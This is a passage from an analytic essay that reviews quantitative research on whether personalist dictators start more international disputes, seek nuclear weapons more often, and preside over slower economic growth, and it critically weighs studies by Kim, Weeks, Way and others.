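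The same chapter also gives unadjusted rates for 1945 to 1999. Bosses and strongmen started disputes in the largest share of years and democracies in one of the smallest, with juntas and machines in between. These rates match Weeks's ordering, but it is less clear that the ordering holds after accounting for where the regimes were located.

### Kim's test

Nam Kyu Kim, a political scientist, suspected that military regimes look aggressive because of border disputes with their neighbours. A country with a contested border builds a large army. The army gains money, autonomy and cohesion, and the government can't easily weaken it without also weakening the country's defences. These advantages put officers in a good position to take power. The contested border also leads to armed clashes, whoever governs. Military rule and conflict would then tend to occur together even if neither caused the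 other.

Kim's results supported the first part of the argument. Kim counted a country as having a territorial rivalry if it had a long-running hostile relationship with another state over land, and used two lists of rivalries, one based on repeated disputes and the other on which states leaders regarded as threatening enemies. With the first list, a new junta was about three times as likely to appear in a country with a territorial rivalry as in a country with no rivalries. With the second, it was about twice as likely. Rivalries over other matters had no such effect.

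Kim then compared how often each type of regime started disputes between 1946 and 2000, using 849,862 directed dyad-years. All the models controlled for factors such as military strength, alliances and whether the two states were neighbours. Some also controlled for territorial rivalries, and some gave every pair of states its own baseline. These baselines matter because India and Pakistan would have more disputes than Bolivia and Nepal under almost any governments, for reasons that control variables don't fully capture. Kim also ran the comparison on 5,986 country-years, counting all the disputes each state started in a year.

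Converted into ratios, with democracies as 1, the results are these:

| | Pairs: basic controls | Pairs: territorial rivalries added | Pairs: rivalries and each pair's own baseline | Country-years: rivalries and each country's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
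| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first three columns are odds ratios, and the last is a ratio of the number of disputes started.

With only basic controls, juntas start more disputes than machines, as Weeks expected and as Lai and Slater did too. Once territorial rivalries are included, the gap is small enough to be due to chance. When each pair of countries has its own baseline, juntas start fewer disputes than machines, but that difference could also be due to chance. Kim concludes that military regimes fight more because they are in more dangerous places.

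A reviewer suggested instead that countries with few restraints on violence might both let the army into politics and fail to settle their borders peacefully. Kim replied that such countries should then be aggressive on every issue. But juntas and strongmen started more disputes than machines only when territory was at issue.

This counts against Lai and Slater's theory and, to a lesser degree, Weeks's account of juntas. But the figure for bosses hardly depends on rivalry. Bosses were the most belligerent type in every dyadic model, and Kim puts their rate at about three times that of democracies and six times that of monarchies. Their odds are roughly double those of machines, the more relevant comparison for the claim about personalism.

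### Bosses and strongmen

Kim's results support the claim about personalist regimes for only one of the two personalist types, and that type isn't strongmen. In the simplest model, strongmen and juntas have almost identical ratios. When the model includes rivalries and pair baselines, the ratio for strongmen is about the same as the ratio for machines. Kim's examples of strongmen are Idi Amin, Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, Rafael Trujillo and Muammar Gaddafi, some of the best-known personalist dictators. On this evidence, rulers of their type didn't start disputes at a reliably higher rate than the leaders of ruling parties.

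Neither side in the earlier debate predicted this. Lai and Slater expected bosses to be among the calmer types, and Weeks expected them to behave like strongmen. If the lack of an elite audience were the whole explanation, it should make both officers and civilians more aggressive. Perhaps it does, but something else offsets the effect in officers. A strongman came to power through the army and knows how other officers might do the same, so he may have more reason than a civilian to keep his forces weak and close to home. This is a guess, and Kim's tests don't address it directly.

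Kim's categories may also help explain the result. Kim counted as juntas all the hybrid regimes in which the army shared power, including Egypt from 1953, Indonesia under Suharto and Paraguay under Alfredo Stroessner. Many historians would call some of those one-man regimes. Including them makes the juntas more like the strongmen, and could hide a real difference between officers who answer to colleagues and officers who don't. Kim's machines have a similar problem, because they include hybrids of party and personalist rule, as well as the Soviet Union in Stalin's last years.

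That may explain why machines look more prone to starting disputes in Kim's results than in Weeks's. In Kim's simplest model they are statistically indistinguishable from democracies, as Weeks found. With territorial rivalries included, they start significantly more disputes than democracies do, and with pair baselines their odds of starting one are about 1.6 times as high. The difference disappears in the country-year tests. Whether machines are as peaceful as democracies therefore depends on the model, and may also depend on whether regimes like Stalin's count as machines.

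Weeks's own classification avoids some of these problems, but by Kim's count it puts about 30% of autocratic country-years into a residual category, "other authoritarian", outside her four types. Kim tried combining Weeks's personalism score with a civilian–military classification from other data, and separately tried Geddes's original party and military categories. Military-led dictatorships did not start more disputes than civilian ones in either case.

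### How large the difference is

The boss's ratio is above 3 in the paired data but only about 1.6 in the country-year data. The country-year ratio is also about 1.6 with basic controls, so giving each country its own baseline doesn't explain the gap. The two methods measure slightly different things. The paired data estimate how likely a regime is to start a dispute with a given opponent, allowing for how close and how strong that opponent is. The country-year data measure how many disputes a regime starts altogether, which is closer to what most people understand by the claim that personalist rulers fight more.

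The country-year estimate is also less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.4, compared with 2.4 to 4.6 for the paired estimate. But the paired interval overstates that estimate's precision. Kim's calculation allows for observations of the same pair being related, but it treats a country's disputes with two different neighbours as separate evidence. A calculation of that kind counts Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait, both decided by one man, as if two unrelated rulers had ordered them. The country-year figures group the evidence by country, so their interval better reflects how much evidence there is.

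A cautious estimate is that civilian personalist rulers start between one and a half and three times as many disputes as democracies, with the lower end better supported than the usual summaries suggest. The result is less likely to come from trivial incidents, because Kim's main findings also held for disputes in which someone used force and for international crises, a separate list that leaves out accidental and unauthorized clashes. They also held when Kim dropped pairs of states that were too far apart and too weak to fight each other, which make up most of the 849,862 observations.

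A state that makes the first military move may be pre-empting an attack that it has good reason to expect, so Kim ran the tests again with the state that wanted to change the status quo by force as the initiator. With rivalries and pair baselines included, bosses had about four times democracies' odds of initiating, and machines and strongmen each had about twice those odds. The bosses' lead grew under this definition, whereas it should have shrunk if they had been shooting first mainly out of fear.

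### What bosses quarrel about

Bosses also differ from military regimes in the role territory plays in their disputes. The high rate for bosses, and the low rates for democracies and monarchies, stood out only in disputes over something other than territory, such as another government's policies or survival.

This fits some theories about unchecked rulers better than others. If bosses fought mainly because they could take land and share the proceeds among supporters, we would expect them to stand out in disputes over land. The theory that they fight because no audience at home can restrain them fits somewhat better, since such a ruler might quarrel about almost anything, including insults and ideology. The idea that these rulers are unusually ready to see enemies also fits better.

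The subject of the extra disputes also affects how much harm they are likely to do. Kim cites earlier studies in which territorial disputes escalated more often and killed more people than other disputes. If a boss's extra disputes are mostly not about territory, twice as many disputes would probably mean less than twice as many wars.

### Whether personalism is the cause

Kim has fairly good evidence that rivalry, though a plausible hidden cause, does not explain the result for bosses. Territorial rivalries made juntas more likely to appear but had no systematic relationship with the appearance of bosses or strongmen. Adding them to the model changed the boss's ratio little.

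When Kim also allowed for rivalries of every kind, the strongman's ratio fell to about 1.1. That drop arguably means little because the test is too severe. One of the two lists of rivals defines them as states that have had at least three disputes over the same issues. A strongman who repeatedly provokes a neighbour creates a rivalry, and controlling for that rivalry then attributes his later attacks to it. Kim acknowledges a version of this problem for military rulers, who might start territorial rivalries to strengthen their position. The boss's ratio was still about 2.4 under this test.

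Revolution is a more troublesome shared cause, because it brings aggressive people to power and destroys the institutions that might have restrained them. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) found that revolutions that ended in a personalist dictatorship were significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that ended in another form of government. Since every country compared had just had a revolution, revolution alone can't explain the difference.

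Colgan and Weeks think revolution and personalist rule matter in combination. Revolution selects a leader who wants to change the international order and tolerates risk, and personalist rule keeps him in place with nobody to stop him. But their comparison does not rule out that a revolutionary who pushes aside his comrades and rules alone was already the most aggressive of them, and would have started just as many conflicts if they had stayed in power. Comparing how revolutionary leaders behaved before and after they got rid of their colleagues would help test this.

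The finding suggests that one shouldn't apply the average for personalist regimes to every personalist ruler. A ruler who inherited the position, or rose through a bureaucracy and slowly accumulated power, did not come to power through a revolution, which is half of the combination that Colgan and Weeks describe.

Conflict may also cause personalism. A ruler at war can call his rivals traitors, set up new security forces, and send unreliable generals to the front or to prison. If this happens often, some regimes in the data became personalist because they were already in conflict. Kim predicted each year's disputes from the regime's type the year before, so a new dispute can't have caused the regime type used to predict it. This doesn't help much when a conflict lasts for a decade, because the fighting that helped the ruler take control will also produce the next year's incidents.

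The lack of a link between territorial rivalry and new personalist regimes is some evidence against reverse causation. But it only covers how regimes begin, and Geddes's fixed labels don't record a party leader becoming a personalist ruler during a war. Joseph Wright's yearly personalism scores can track that change, so they could be used to check whether a country's disputes began before or after its leader took over the army and the party.

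Kim tried something close to this with the older categories, using a model that compares each pair of states only with itself at other times. This tests whether Argentina became more aggressive when its generals took over, rather than whether Argentina is more aggressive than Mexico. The results resembled those with pair baselines. This design handles permanent differences between countries better than any other in the study, but it uses no information from pairs that never had a dispute or from countries whose regime type never changed.

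### Whether democracies seek out personalist rulers

Madison Schramm's *Why Democracies Fight Dictators* (2025) argues that democracies are readier to use force against personalist rulers than against other autocrats. This reopens the question of who starts disputes between democracies and personalist regimes, which Reiter and Stam seemed to have settled. A single ruler is easier to vilify than a politburo, and it is easier to promise voters that a war will remove him.

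Both could be right, because the state that makes the first military move in a dispute may not be the one that turns it into a war. Suppose a dictator initiates a dispute by moving troops towards a neighbour's border and threatening a democracy that has promised to protect the neighbour. The democracy responds with a month of bombing, although it would have negotiated with a military junta that had done the same. The war is then partly a result of how democracies treat dictators, but a count of initiations would attribute it entirely to the dictator.

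If Schramm is right, personalist rule would still be associated with more war, but changing the ruler's behaviour would prevent only some of the extra wars. Comparisons that count involvement in wars rather than initiation would also exaggerate how aggressive personalist rulers are.

### How much depends on the man

A ruler's character should matter more in a regime without checks, for better or worse. Studies of leaders provide some evidence on this, but it is mixed.

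Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam reported in 2005 that older leaders generally start more disputes than younger ones, but that in personalist regimes older rulers start fewer. This is hard to reconcile with Valenzuela Correa and Smith's finding that autocrats start more disputes the longer they have been in office, because rulers age as they stay in power. Both findings can be true if rulers' ages differ mainly because they took power at different ages. A man who seized power at 30 and has ruled for 15 years is still younger than one who has just taken over at 60. The studies may also describe different groups of rulers, because "autocrats" includes leaders of machines and juntas as well as personalist rulers.

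Horowitz and Stam, cited by Kim, studied more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found that those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. Weeks's category of strongman does not distinguish these leaders from combat veterans.

*Checks and Balances* tests her theory most directly, by adding a score for how willing each leader was to use force. If colleagues restrain the leader of a machine, a belligerent leader should make little difference there but a large difference in a boss regime. As expected, countries ruled by bosses were more likely to start a dispute when the leader was more willing to use force. Contrary to the prediction, the same was true of machines. In juntas, strongman regimes and democracies, the leader's willingness made almost no difference.

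Taken at face value, that finding would be a serious problem for Weeks's argument, because a machine's elite audience is supposed to prevent this. But the test is rough. It controls for the time since the last dispute but not for neighbours, military strength or rivalries, and the chapter warns that a paired analysis might give a different result. Most strongmen and junta leaders also score high on willingness to use force, so there are few low scorers to compare them with, and the test could miss a real effect among them.

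### From disputes to wars

Almost all the evidence so far is about disputes. The popular claim is that personalist rulers start more wars, and the evidence for that is weaker, mainly because there are so few wars to compare.

Debs and Goemans studied wars and found that military dictators and monarchs were more likely to be involved in them than civilian dictators or democratic leaders. This is nearly the reverse of Kim's ranking, in which monarchies start the fewest disputes and civilian personalists the most. Part of the difference arises because Debs and Goemans counted all involvement in wars, not just initiation. They also put every civilian dictator into one group, which averages the record of civilian personalists with that of the far more numerous leaders of ruling parties. Their result is therefore little evidence about whether civilian personalists start more wars, but it is a good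 reason not to assume, without further evidence, that regimes that start more disputes also start more wars.

In her 2014 book, *Dictators at War and Peace*, Weeks finds that personalist rulers lose more of the wars they start than other leaders do, and are more likely to stay in power after a defeat. These findings are the most important evidence for her theory that such rulers take bad gambles because defeat does them little harm.

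The small number of wars is again a problem. Suppose personalist rulers had started 20 wars and won 8 of them, while machines had started 10 and won 7. Chance could easily produce that difference between 40% and 70%. Historians also disagree about who started some wars and who won them, and reclassifying two or three could change the comparison considerably.

Even a reliable difference in victories could have several causes. These rulers may knowingly accept poor odds, believe false reports or have weak armies. Or the leaders of machines may start wars only when they are nearly certain to win, which would give them an excellent record even if their armies were no better than anyone else's.

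The evidence on whether leaders stay in office after a war tests the theory more directly but is harder to interpret. Debs and Goemans found that a war's outcome affects a dictator's hold on office more than a democratic leader's, with no significant difference among kinds of dictator. This may not contradict Weeks, because Debs and Goemans compared military, civilian and royal rulers. If junta leaders usually fell after a defeat and strongmen usually survived, a study that put both in the military group would find a result somewhere in between.

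Rulers also choose when to fight. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders mostly start conflicts when they are secure. If so, the personalist rulers who lose wars were unusually secure to begin with, and their survival rate would overstate the chances of a ruler who was already insecure.

Not every ruler who falls after a defeat has been punished by insiders, either. Amin sent troops into Tanzania in 1978, and in 1979 the Tanzanian army marched to Kampala and drove him from power. His own circle hadn't removed him first, which is what matters for Weeks's theory. The distinction would have mattered less to Amin when he was deciding whether to invade, because a ruler who is safe from his colleagues can still lose power if he attacks a country able to overthrow him.

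## Nuclear weapons: who seeks them, who succeeds and what follows

Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell, and Jessica Weeks argue in *Making It Personal* (2014) that personalist rulers have more to gain from a nuclear weapon than other leaders do, and fewer people around them who could stop them from trying to build one. Idi Amin had little to fear from his own circle, but his army couldn't keep the Tanzanians out of Kampala, and a nuclear weapon might have. Way and Weeks think many personalist rulers share his problem.

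### What the bomb offers a ruler

A dictator who fears invasion would normally want a strong army, but a strong army can also overthrow him. Saddam Hussein worried about this so much that he limited communication even between senior officers, which made joint planning and basic training almost impossible. Hafez al-Assad of Syria was unwilling to promote officers from outside his own Alawi minority. A nuclear programme avoids the problem because it puts military power in the hands of scientists, who command no troops. Once the ruler has a weapon, foreign governments must also worry about who would get it if his regime fell, so even covert attempts to remove him become riskier.

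A personalist ruler also needs few people's consent to pay for a nuclear weapons programme. The leader of a ruling party would have to persuade colleagues who might want the money for something else. North Korea kept funding its programme in the 1990s while large numbers of its people starved. Global Zero, a disarmament campaign, later estimated the country's spending on nuclear weapons at $700 million a year, nearly 2% of its national income. The average country spent about that share on its entire armed forces in 2008.

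Personalist rulers have a less clear advantage in withstanding international penalties. They can blame foreigners for the hardship that sanctions cause and use the treasury to maintain their own standard of living. But Way and Weeks's own draft cites a study by Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright in which sanctions destabilized personalist rulers more than party or military ones, perhaps because personalists often rely on foreign money to pay their supporters.

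The two authors also suggest that many of these rulers are narcissists who want the prestige of having nuclear weapons. This is hard to test, because anyone judging a dictator's personality from a distance may count his nuclear programme as a sign of grandiosity.

Before this work, most statistical studies had found that regime type made little difference to which states sought nuclear weapons. Those studies mainly compared democracies with dictatorships. If personalist dictators were unusually keen on nuclear weapons and other dictators weren't, grouping them together would hide much of the difference.

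### Counting years of pursuit

Personalist regimes are "substantially more likely" to pursue nuclear weapons, according to the published abstract of *Making it Personal*. The detailed figures here come from the January 2012 draft (Way and Weeks 2012), and the published figures may differ.

The draft covers 1946 to 2009 and records whether each country was trying to build a nuclear weapon in each year. States leave the data once they have a weapon. Historians disagree about which programmes were serious, so Way and Weeks ran every analysis with two lists of programme dates. One, by Sonali Singh and Way, includes Egypt and Libya. The other, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, leaves both out but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia.

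They scored personalism with eight of Geddes's questions, and used Joseph Wright's update for the years after 1999. On this measure, they count Stalin and Mao as personalist rulers, but not Khrushchev. They never count Iran as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, although they concede in the draft that many scholars would disagree.

| Draft figures | Singh and Way dates | Jo and Gartzke dates |
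|---|---|---|
| Personalist regime-years spent in pursuit | 7% | 5.4% |
| Other regime-years spent in pursuit | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds ratio for pursuit, plausible proliferators only | 4.95 | 6.11 |
| Hazard ratio for starting a programme, basic model | 2.49 | 2.39 |
| Hazard ratio for starting, plausible proliferators only | 3.04 | 3.20 |
| Programme starts in the data | 17 | 15 |

"Plausible proliferators" leaves out countries such as Vanuatu and the Maldives, whose economies are smaller than that of any state that ever began a nuclear weapons programme.

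The models control for how many neighbours a state has, but the main models leave out its record of disputes. If personalist rulers pick more fights, and then want the bomb because they have made enemies, controlling for disputes would hide some of personalism's effect. The number of neighbours avoids this problem because a government can't easily change it, but it is a crude measure of danger. South Korea, for example, has only one land border, but it is with North Korea.

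This choice would be a weakness if dangerous surroundings produced both personalist rulers and nuclear programmes. But the association between the two was at least as strong when Way and Weeks replaced borders with measures of rivalry or involvement in disputes. Kim also finds that territorial rivalries don't make personalist regimes more likely to appear, which is further evidence against a common cause.

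Personalist regimes differed from both democracies and other dictatorships in how likely they were to pursue nuclear weapons. Non-personalist dictatorships didn't differ significantly from democracies.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the basic models, the odds ratio is about 11 on one list of dates and 25 on the other. Both fall to between 5 and 6 when the models include national income. Almost all of the drop occurs because adding income removes observations with missing data, including the years after 2000, when Libya gave up its programme and North Korea completed its own. The estimates shrink so much without these observations that they probably depend on a handful of countries.

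Way and Weeks checked for this by leaving out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time, and the result held each time. They didn't report leaving out several together, which would have been a harder test. They also compared each country only with itself at other times. In Libya, for example, Gaddafi overthrew the king in 1969 and, by the Singh and Way dates, began seeking the bomb in 1970. The association held in this comparison too, with odds ratios of about 19 and 46, though ratios that large from fewer than 800 observations are not worth taking literally.

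### Counting starts

By Singh and Way's dates, Libya pursued a nuclear weapon for 34 years and France for six. Each started one programme, but only France built a weapon. A regime that is bad at building nuclear weapons therefore adds far more years of pursuit to the data than one that builds them quickly, so it would look more interested in them even if it were no more likely to start a programme.

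The hazard ratios avoid this by dropping each country as soon as it begins a programme. They range from about 2.4 to 3.2 across the eight models, and half are significant at the 5% level. The first is 2.49, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 6.7. The data are therefore compatible both with no difference and with personalist regimes starting programmes at six times the rate of others.

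Seventeen starts are too few to settle more than this. Suppose personalist regimes made up a fifth of the country-years and accounted for seven of the starts. Their rate of starting would be 2.8 times that of other regimes. Reclassifying two of the seven rulers as non-personalist would lower the ratio to about 1.7. Several codings are open to dispute, including those for China, whose programme began in 1955 under Mao, and Iran, whose programme began in 1985 under Khomeini. Geddes and her co-authors class Mao's regime as a party regime.

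Even at the higher ratio, only about 8% of personalist regimes would start a programme within twenty years, compared with about 3% of other regimes.

Way and Weeks also found no sign that the effect of personalism changed over the nuclear age, but a test on so few starts could easily miss a change. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) argues that the causes of proliferation have shifted over time. If so, an average that includes Mao's decision in the 1950s may be a poor guide to what a ruler would decide now.

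### Rival explanations

The whole field has this difficulty. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier studies had treated as significant causes. One of his methods estimates a variable's effect alongside many different combinations of the others, to see whether the effect persists. Another fits a model to some of the cases and checks how well it predicts the rest. Only a minority of the variables explained past proliferation well, and even fewer improved predictions. This is a reason to expect that a typical finding in this literature will look weaker when someone else tests it. Bell's abstract doesn't report a separate result for personalism, so this result isn't evidence against that variable in particular.

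Solingen and Malnight (2023) point out in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* that a poor result in such tests doesn't prove that a variable has no effect. They add that researchers count every year as a separate observation, although the years aren't truly independent. Their preferred explanation is whether a country's ruling coalition wants to join the world economy. They argue that governments that want to join have tended to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s. This could explain part of the personalist pattern if one-man rulers are more likely than others to keep their economies closed. They don't consider the amount a country trades a good test, because a government can commit itself to openness while trade is still low, as South Korea's did in 1964. However, the Singh and Way list has South Korea seeking the bomb from 1970 to 1978, which fits their explanation poorly.

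Research on the rulers themselves poses a more direct challenge. In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) studied 1,322 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and identified which had taken part in a rebellion before coming to power. They expected former rebels to value national independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection and accept more risk. Their broad definition of a rebel includes Charles de Gaulle and David Ben-Gurion as well as Mao and Saddam.

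In their main model, a former rebel has nearly a 25% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with about 4% for an otherwise similar leader who was never a rebel. The ratio is more informative than the percentages, which assume that the leader has spent no years in office without a programme. The same model gives West Germany, which never pursued the bomb, a 28% chance of doing so in 1974, under a chancellor with no rebel past.

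Fuhrmann and Horowitz then added personalist rule to the model. Former rebels still had about seven times the odds of pursuing a weapon. Personalist regimes had about 2.9 times the odds, but this result was significant only at the 10% level.

A ruler's rebel past comes before his regime, so by Way and Weeks's own standard it is fair to control for it. If rebels tend both to become personalist rulers and to want the bomb, some of the effect that Way and Weeks attribute to the regime is due to the ruler's rebel past. But the lower figure for personalism could also arise because Fuhrmann and Horowitz used a third list of nuclear programmes, or because they controlled for things that a personalist ruler may himself decide, such as whether his country has a superpower ally.

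The two explanations are also hard to separate in the best-known cases, because Stalin, Mao, Gaddafi, Saddam and Kim Il-sung were all former rebels who ruled alone. But former rebels were still more likely to seek the bomb when the analysis left out personalist regimes, so a rebel past isn't just another sign of personalist rule. Kim Jong-il had never been a rebel but continued his father's programme. The rebel finding supports Weeks's idea that what rulers learned on their way to power affects how they use it, more than it supports her idea that they act because nobody can punish them.

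### Why many of them fail

Wanting a bomb is much easier than building one. Jacques Hymans and Alexander Montgomery, who study why nuclear programmes stall, blame neo-patrimonial rule, in which the ruler treats the state as his own property and hands out its offices as favours. A ruler who appoints people for loyalty, and frightens them, is likely to get neither able engineers nor honest reports of failure. (If AI could do some of the engineers' work, this limit would matter less.)

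Way and Weeks distinguish neo-patrimonial from personalist rule, because one man can dominate a state that still has a capable bureaucracy. Stalin's Soviet Union is their example. The distinction turns out to matter a good deal for the record of success. These are six programmes that began under rulers whom the draft either treats as personalist or uses to illustrate the argument, with the Singh and Way dates:

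| Ruler at the start | Years of pursuit | First weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Stalin, Soviet Union | 1945–1948 | 1949 |
| Mao Zedong, China | 1955–1963 | 1964 |
| Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt | 1965–1974 | None |
| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 1970–2003 | None |
| Kim Il-sung, North Korea | 1980–2005 | 2006 |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | 1982–1995 | None |

Three of the six succeeded, as did six of the other twelve programmes on the Singh and Way list, which excludes the American one. The average time to a first weapon was also similar, at 13 years for the three successes in the table and 11 for the other six. On these figures, personalist rulers don't look worse at building bombs than other leaders.

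The comparison makes personalist rulers look somewhat better than it should, because programmes end without a weapon for different reasons. Brazil and Argentina gave theirs up around the time they became democracies, which shows restraint more than incompetence. But the table also suggests that it is too simple to say personalist rulers fail. All three successful personalist programmes were in communist states with a mass party and a large bureaucracy. Iraq's Ba'ath Party was a mass organization too, so having such a party wasn't enough, and six cases can't prove that it helped. Success also became rarer overall. By the Singh and Way dates, six of the nine programmes begun before 1970 produced a weapon, but only three of the nine begun since then had done so by 2009.

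Iraq's and Libya's nuclear programmes failed in quite different ways. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, reconstructed both from documents and interviews with scientists and officials. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, she explains that personalist leaders weaken the state to concentrate power, but in different ways. Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions altogether in pursuit of what he called a "stateless state". Both rulers found it burdensome to manage the details themselves and hard to check what their scientists were doing.

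Libya's nuclear programme failed badly, but Iraq's was dangerously close to a major breakthrough when the Gulf War ceasefire of 1991 interrupted it. Saddam lost the programme largely because he made the mistake of invading Kuwait and was defeated, not simply because he had made his scientists incompetent. If he had waited a few years to invade, he might have had a bomb.

North Korea is the clearest example of a personalist regime that succeeded in building nuclear weapons. It took 26 years by Singh and Way's dates, and the programme continued through a famine and the death of the ruler who began it. Way and Weeks conclude that a ruler with enough power at home can make up for inefficiency with persistence. A government accountable for the cost would probably have stopped.

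The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, observes that two dictators who ended their nuclear programmes later lost their regimes and their lives. Authoritarian leaders may therefore now have a personal interest in keeping such programmes. Way and Weeks say that Kim Jong-il sped up his programme after Saddam's fall, and they warn that overthrowing one such ruler may make the others more determined. This fits their theory, but Saddam's fall can't explain why North Korea started its programme, because both lists date the start to the early 1980s, more than twenty years earlier.

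### Rulers who could build one

Many more states have been able to build a bomb than have built one. Nearly thirty have at some time had *nuclear latency*, the technical capacity to make a weapon fairly quickly. Studies disagree about whether latency makes a state more likely to start disputes. *When personalism matters* (2024) proposes that latency emboldens mainly personalist rulers, which could reconcile these findings.

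A ruler may think that other states will hesitate to attack a country that could respond by building a nuclear bomb, or by using one later. That belief makes threatening his neighbours seem safer. In other regimes, colleagues or intelligence chiefs might tell him that he is overrating the protection, but in a personalist regime they are likely to keep quiet. Some evidence suggests that nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without yet having one, helped embolden Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait.

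The study covers 1945 to 2000 and counts a state as latent if it ran at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, the two ways of making bomb material. For an otherwise average pair of states, latency raised the chance that one would start a dispute with the other in a given year from 0.015% to 0.021%. That is a 40% increase, but only six more disputes per 100,000 directed dyad-years. Personalist regimes also had a higher predicted probability of latency in a given year, about 10% compared with 5% for other regimes.

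The evidence for a combined effect of nuclear latency and personalism on dispute initiation is fairly thin. Latency had more effect as a regime's personalism score rose, but the effect differed reliably from zero only for regimes scoring above about 0.66 out of 1, and then only at the 10% level. In one of the study's robustness checks, the combined effect narrowly missed significance even at that level. Earlier work on the same question found that a leader's hawkishness made no difference to how often latent states started disputes, which fits poorly with a theory about emboldened hawks.

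Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a ruler who already intends to bully his neighbours has good reason to build an enrichment plant first. The result held when the study gave each pair of states its own baseline, so permanent differences between countries can't explain it, but changes in a ruler's intentions still could. The study also doesn't separate bosses from strongmen, although Kim found that the two types behave quite differently.

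### Rulers who have one

A ruler who wanted nuclear weapons because he distrusted his army still needs soldiers to guard and launch them. If only he can order a launch, an enemy may escape retaliation by killing him at the start of a war, so the ruler has a reason to fire early in a crisis. If he lets his commanders decide, he gives them more power than he was willing to give them in a conventional army.

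Bad advice would also become more dangerous. The loyal but weak adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model errs mostly by raising false alarms. In a nuclear crisis, a false alarm could lead the ruler to launch against an attack that isn't coming.

*The Fragile Balance of Terror*, edited by nuclear strategy specialists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan, examines whether deterrence will hold in a world with newer nuclear states. Theory on personalist regimes and how leaders make nuclear decisions is much more developed than the evidence. Younger specialists responding to the book call for more research on both subjects in a collection reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2023).

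According to a Stanton Foundation research memo (2023), Rose McDermott argues that personalist leaders such as Kim Jong-un are harder to deter because they are more impulsive and vengeful than other leaders. The two traits may have different effects, though. An impulsive ruler is dangerous because he may act before thinking about the consequences. A vengeful ruler may be hard to restrain once a war has begun, but his enemies have good reason to believe he would retaliate, which makes them less likely to attack him.

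The memo predicts that acquiring a nuclear deterrent will make a ruler who feared invasion more fearful, or at least no calmer, because feeling powerful leads people to see more threats. Future research still needs to test this. If it is right, the bomb could make a ruler safer without making him feel safer, and he would continue to act as if he were under threat.

There are very few historical cases to check any of this against. By Way and Weeks's measure, the clear examples of personalist rulers with nuclear weapons are Stalin from 1949, Mao from 1964, and Kim Jong-il and Kim Jong-un since 2006. Some scholars would add Vladimir Putin. Mao's troops fought Soviet border guards in 1969, less than five years after China's first test, so having the bomb didn't make him avoid risks. But none of these rulers has used a nuclear weapon in war. The United States, a democracy, is the only state that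 has.

Stalin, Mao and the Kims account for about 36 years of personalist rule with nuclear weapons. If the risk of nuclear use had been 8% in each of those years, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. The record therefore can't rule out an annual risk of nearly 8%, which would make nuclear use more likely than not over a decade.

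## Evidence on economic and social policy under unchecked rulers

Every government makes economic policy every year, so there is far more evidence about it than about nuclear crises. "Erratic policy" could mean worse results on average, more varied results, or an occasional catastrophe. Suppose machine regimes all grow at 2% a year. If every personalist regime grew at 1%, their results would be worse but no more varied. If half of them grew at 5% and half shrank by 1%, their average would match that of the machine regimes and only the spread would differ. A regime that grows steadily for thirty years, apart from one famine, may have a respectable average even if the famine killed millions.

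*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares average growth across regimes, while *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) and *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimate how much growth differs from one leader to the next. Neither approach is much use for studying catastrophes, because they are rare and the data on them are often unreliable. *Leader Value Added* leaves out years in which income per head rose or fell by more than 40%. Some of the largest of these changes occurred in Iraq during the Gulf War and in Rwanda during the genocide. Leaving out such years makes sense for measuring ordinary growth, but it removes some of the worst catastrophes from the data.

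### Average growth

Between 1961 and 2010, democracies grew by 2.4% a year and personalist autocracies by about 1.4%, according to Blattman and colleagues. Institutionalized autocracies, where a party or some other body shares power with the ruler, grew by 2.3%. An extra percentage point of growth each year makes a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

Personalist rulers might govern countries that would have grown slowly anyway, so the study compares each country with itself under different regimes. It also adjusts for worldwide trends and for income in the previous four years. The adjustment for past income matters because regimes often change during recessions, and the new ruler would otherwise be blamed for a slump he inherited.

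The answer depends on how one measures personalism. These are the estimated differences in income per head between personalist and other autocracies in the first year after a change of regime:

| Measure of personalism | Difference | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation: control of political office and freedom from party and army | −1.0% | Yes |
| Veto players: branches of government able to block a policy | −0.9% | Yes |
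| Geddes's personalist label, including hybrids | −0.6% | No |
| Wright's personalism score | +0.1% | No |
| Polity's score for constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
| V-Dem's score for concentration of power in the executive | +0.2% | No |

Blattman and colleagues conclude that wherever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, the personalist ones are responsible. That is a fair summary, but four of the six measures show no clear growth penalty. The result for Geddes's label is stronger with most other versions of the income data. The result for Wright's score, which is probably the most careful measure of how far a ruler controls his party and army, is close to zero.

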